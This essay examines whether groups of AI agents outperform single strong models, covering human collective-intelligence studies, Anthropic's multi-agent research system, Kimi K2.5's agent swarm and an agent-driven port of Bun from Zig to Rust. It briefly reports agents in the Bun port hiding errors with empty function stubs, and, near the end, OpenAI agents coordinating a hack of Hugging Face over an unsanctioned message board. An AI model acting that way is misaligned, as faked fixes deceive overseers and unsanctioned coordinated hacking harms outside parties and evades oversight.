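Language may also suit some kinds of content better than others. In *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing*, Futrell and Hahn (2025) simulated codes with low statistical dependence between earlier and later parts of a message. These codes broke messages into nearly independent pieces, much as languages use words and phrases. This fits the idea that agents can exchange text efficiently when a task divides into separate parts, but the simulations didn't test teamwork.

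### Why some groups do better than others

Anita Woolley and colleagues (2010) reported that a group's success depends on more than the abilities of its members. They gave 192 small groups a range of tasks, such as brainstorming, visual puzzles and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single statistical factor accounted for about 43% of the variation in performance. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* compares this with tests of individual intelligence, in which the first factor typically explains 30% to 50%.

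The factor also predicted how well groups did on a further task, with a correlation of 0.52 for a game of draughts against a computer and 0.28 for an architectural design. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* gives the factor's correlation with members' average intelligence as only 0.15, so average intelligence explained about 2% of the variation in the factor. Groups scored higher when their members were better at reading emotions and took more equal turns in conversation.

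Critics dispute both the factor and its independence from individual ability. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta found that members' average IQ explained about 80% of the differences between groups. *High-performing teams* aimed to test this result against Woolley's. *Interaction among participants in a collective intelligence experiment* describes a meta-analysis that also cast doubt on the factor. The measurements have problems too. A few groups that made no effort on any task could make scores on all the tasks correlate, and the usual test of reading emotions is too easy to distinguish well between most people.

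The factor also doesn't measure whether working together helps. *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence in Human Teams* distinguishes a group that performs consistently across tasks from one whose members achieve more together than they could alone. A group could score above other groups on every task and still do worse than its best member would alone.

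Results from teams of AI agents look more like Bates and Gupta's, since Kim and colleagues found that measures of coordination added very little to their predictions. But human studies can't show how much teamwork could make up for weak members, because even the least able participants could reason about all the tasks.

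## Have large groups of AI agents outperformed a single strong model?

Companies now run groups of AI agents, sometimes dozens or hundreds at once, on real jobs. Some report that a group did far better than one agent, but how much such a result means depends on what resources the single agent had.

### What a fair test would compare

A fair test gives the group and the single model the same total budget. The group's budget has to cover its coordinator, its failed attempts, and its share of the cost of building and searching the store. Matching the number of tokens isn't enough, because a large model's tokens usually cost more than a small one's. The single model should be the best available, with good tools and enough time to use its budget. If the claim is about lightweight agents, the group's agents also have to be weaker than that model.

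A test that gave a single model one attempt in the same time as a group of agents would favour the group, because the group can use more computation in that time. Together, the 1,000 agents in the example perform about 1.5 quadrillion operations a second. A large model that used 100 billion parameters per token could process 7,500 tokens a second with the same computation. But if it also wrote 50 tokens a second, it would have to run 150 times as long as the group to use the same amount of computation, ignoring the tokens it read.

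### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a team of AI agents that answers research questions. A lead agent plans the work and saves the plan outside its context window in case the window fills up. It then creates subagents, typically three to five at once, which search in parallel, each in its own context window. They report to the lead agent, which either creates more subagents or writes the answer. Another agent then adds the citations.

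On Anthropic's own set of research questions, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. If that figure is relative, a single-agent score of 40% would correspond to a team score of about 76%. One task was to identify all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team split it into subtasks and found the answers, while the single agent searched step by step and failed.

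Anthropic thinks teams of agents work mainly because they can use enough tokens to solve a problem. In its analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%. These percentages suggest that a single agent could gain a lot by searching for longer, though they don't show how much of the team's advantage came from extra tokens. Upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the older model's token budget did.

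In Anthropic's data, an agent uses on average about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many tokens as one agent. The difference in cost may have been much smaller, because Anthropic then charged a fifth as much for Sonnet 4's tokens as for Opus 4's. If the Sonnet 4 subagents used 12 of every 15 tokens, the team would cost only about 1.35 times as much as a single Opus 4 agent. However, the token averages cover many kinds of task and may not apply to this test.

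Early versions of Anthropic's multi-agent system did a lot of unnecessary work, and some created 50 subagents for a simple question. When the lead agent told subagents only to research the semiconductor shortage, one investigated the 2021 car-chip crisis and two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic then had the lead agent give more detailed instructions and told it how many subagents each kind of question needed. The subagents still couldn't coordinate with one another, and the lead agent had to wait for the slowest subagent in each batch.

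### A coordinator trained to save time

Anthropic improved its lead agent mostly by changing its prompts. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, instead trained a model to coordinate others. The company's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), calls the system an agent swarm. *SwarmBench* (2026), a paper that tests how well language models coordinate agent swarms, uses the term for teams in which a coordinator creates subagents during the task, runs them in parallel and combines their results.

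Moonshot trained the coordinator with reinforcement learning, and one of the actions it could take was to create a subagent. The website Prompt Engineering Guide describes two of the rewards. One depended on the quality of the final result. The other depended on whether the subagents completed their tasks, so the coordinator gained nothing by creating many subagents that did no useful work.

The training also measured how long the work took. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5*, the company's announcement of the model, defines the number of critical steps as

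*C* = Σₜ (*m*ₜ + maxᵢ *s*ₜᵢ)

At each stage *t*, the coordinator takes *m*ₜ steps and subagent *i* takes *s*ₜᵢ. The subagents work at the same time, so the critical steps are the coordinator's steps plus those of the slowest subagent. Suppose the coordinator takes 2 steps and three subagents take 10, 12 and 30. The total is 54 steps, but only 32 are critical. Only splitting the longest job would reduce the critical steps, to 17 if it were split into two jobs of 15 steps.

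This measure encourages speed but doesn't discourage using more steps in total. Ten more subagents with 29 steps each would add 290 steps to the total but leave the number of critical steps at 32.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, gives the reported limits as 100 subagents and 1,500 steps for Kimi K2.5, and 300 subagents and 4,000 steps for its successor, K2.6. If a swarm reached both limits, its subagents would average about 13 to 15 steps each. According to the survey, outsiders can't fully reproduce the K2.5 training, and the K2.6 figures are claims about a product.

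The table shows the scores Moonshot AI published for K2.5. WideSearch tests whether agents can collect large sets of facts, and agents score higher when they find more of the right items and include fewer wrong ones.

| Arrangement | BrowseComp | WideSearch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent | 60.6% | 72.7% |
| One agent with context management | 74.9% | Not given |
| Swarm | 78.4% | 79.0% |

The swarm scored 17.8 percentage points higher than a single agent on BrowseComp. Discarding or condensing old material in the single agent's context raised its score by 14.3 points, so the swarm's lead over the improved single agent was only 3.5 points. The swarm also scored only half a point higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 77.9% according to Prompt Engineering Guide.

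The time saved was more impressive, with the swarm running up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent on WideSearch. These scores and times don't account for cost, so we can't tell from them whether the swarm was a better use of the same money. Kimi K2.5 is also a large model, with about a trillion parameters, of which it uses 32 billion per token.

### Half a million lines of code in 11 days

Anthropic wrote in 2025 that most programming involves fewer tasks that agents can do in parallel than research does. A year later, one of its engineers used dozens of agents at once to rewrite a large program.

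*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory mistakes that had made Bun crash. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. The rewrite took 11 days and about 50 workflows, each repeating a cycle of writing, reviewing and correcting code. At the peak, four workflows ran at once with 16 agents each. Sumner supervised alone, reading the output and changing the workflows when something went wrong.

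For much of the work, Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, one of the strongest models of its time. Before the agents began translating code, Sumner and Claude spent about three hours working out how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust. Claude recorded the result in a guide, and other agents compiled a table of when each piece of memory should be released. Agents reviewed both documents, and every agent that translated code had to follow them. The documents were a small shared store that settled many decisions the agents would otherwise have made separately.

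Sumner tried the process on three files, then started it on all 1,448. Within minutes, agents working in the same copy of the code were disrupting one another. One ran a command that set aside all unfinished changes, another restored them, and a reset command followed. Separate copies for all 64 agents would have filled the disk, so Sumner had the agents share four copies and let them save specific files but not run commands that affected everyone's work.

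### Why the work could be divided

Unlike the subagents in Yan's Flappy Bird example, the agents translating files and their reviewers could answer most questions about what the new program should do by checking the original files.

The compiler then reported about 16,000 errors, which became the list of remaining tasks. The workflow grouped them by part of the program and divided them among the 64 agents. For each batch, one agent wrote fixes, two reviewed them for mistakes, and another applied the corrections. Much like the reviewer at Cognition, the reviewers saw the changed code but not the reasoning behind it. An agent could fix many of these errors without knowing what most of the other agents were doing.

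Some problems still needed a view of the whole program. Sumner wanted to split Bun into about 100 parts that the compiler could process separately, but many of them had circular dependencies. Agents had to work out where the code belonged before they could divide the errors. Some agents also hid errors by replacing functions with empty versions, so Sumner told reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

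Bun's tests could catch such tricks because they checked what the program did. They contained more than a million checks and were written in TypeScript, so they worked on both the old and new versions. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on all six platforms.

Without such checks, small error rates would have ruined the project. If agents translated each file correctly 99% of the time, the chance of getting all 1,448 right would be about one in two million. Compiler errors and failed tests let the agents detect mistakes and try again.

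The tests didn't catch everything. Sumner lists 19 known bugs that the rewrite introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one line in Zig checked a condition and also added a file to a list that Bun's development server needed. The Rust version worked during testing, but Rust removes that kind of check from released programs, so the released version never added the file to the list.

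Sumner works at Anthropic and used an Anthropic model, but outsiders can confirm part of the account. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, searched the installed Claude Code program and found the names of 563 Rust source files that appear to come from the new Bun. This confirms that the port is in use but doesn't show how the agents produced it.

The rewrite had no single-agent comparison either. The agents wrote 690 million tokens, and the whole job cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. A single agent writing 50 tokens a second would need about 160 days to write that many. It could follow the same guide, take one file at a time and run the same tests, probably at a similar cost. The best-supported benefit of using many agents is that the work took 11 days instead of about five months. That mattered a great deal, because Sumner thinks that three engineers would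 have needed a year and that Bun would never have paid for it.

### Thirty thousand agents at once

Much larger numbers of agents are already running. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic announced in September 2026 that its most-used internal platform had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August.

The 30,000 agents didn't necessarily work as a team. The total would be the same if 3,000 employees each ran ten agents on unrelated tasks. Anthropic's other main figure, that Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development, measures how much of that work Claude does under human supervision, not how well agents work together. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Anthropic's monitoring is meant to catch problems that develop gradually across several agents, so at least some agents presumably affect one another.

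Agents can coordinate with one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, over several days.

### What weaker agents would have to do

Anthropic's research system, Kimi's swarm and the Bun port all used strong models. Their results support using many agents when a job divides well and speed matters. They don't test the claim that lightweight agents unable to do a job alone can do it together, for no more than a strong model would cost.

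A process like the Bun port might work with weaker agents, up to a point. Suppose each fix removes one error but introduces *r* new ones on average. Clearing 16,000 errors then takes

16,000 / (1 − *r*)

fixes. A strong model with *r* = 0.2 would need 20,000, and a weak one with *r* = 0.9 would need 160,000. If the weak model's fixes cost a tenth as much, it would still be 20% cheaper. But if *r* reached 1, the agents would create errors as fast as they removed them, and no number of agents would finish the job. The formula also assumes that the compiler and tests find every error. A new scientific theory has no compiler, so weak agents could spend a long time building on mistakes that nobody had noticed.

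None of the three systems provides an equal-cost test of lightweight agents, and neither do experiments with fixed token budgets. Kim and colleagues gave teams of GPT-5 nano agents roughly as many tokens as one GPT-5 agent, but at release OpenAI charged 25 times as much per token for GPT-5 as for GPT-5 nano. For the same money, the small agents could have used far more tokens.

When Li and colleagues had models search with command-line tools, GPT-5.4 nano answered 62.9% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 80.0%. Eleven attempts by GPT-5.4 nano would cost roughly as much as one by Claude. If each attempt independently had a 62.9% chance of success on every question, a majority of the eleven would be right on about 81% of the questions, slightly more than Claude.

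However, attempts by the same model are unlikely to be independent. If all eleven always failed on the same questions, the group would still score 62.9%, which is why the diversity that Singer and Garzino Demo call for matters. Agents that shared useful documents could do better than a simple vote, or they could spread one agent's mistake to the rest. GPT-5.4 with the search tool from Vuong and colleagues did much better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same questions, so a fair test against it would have to give the small agents the same tool and budget.
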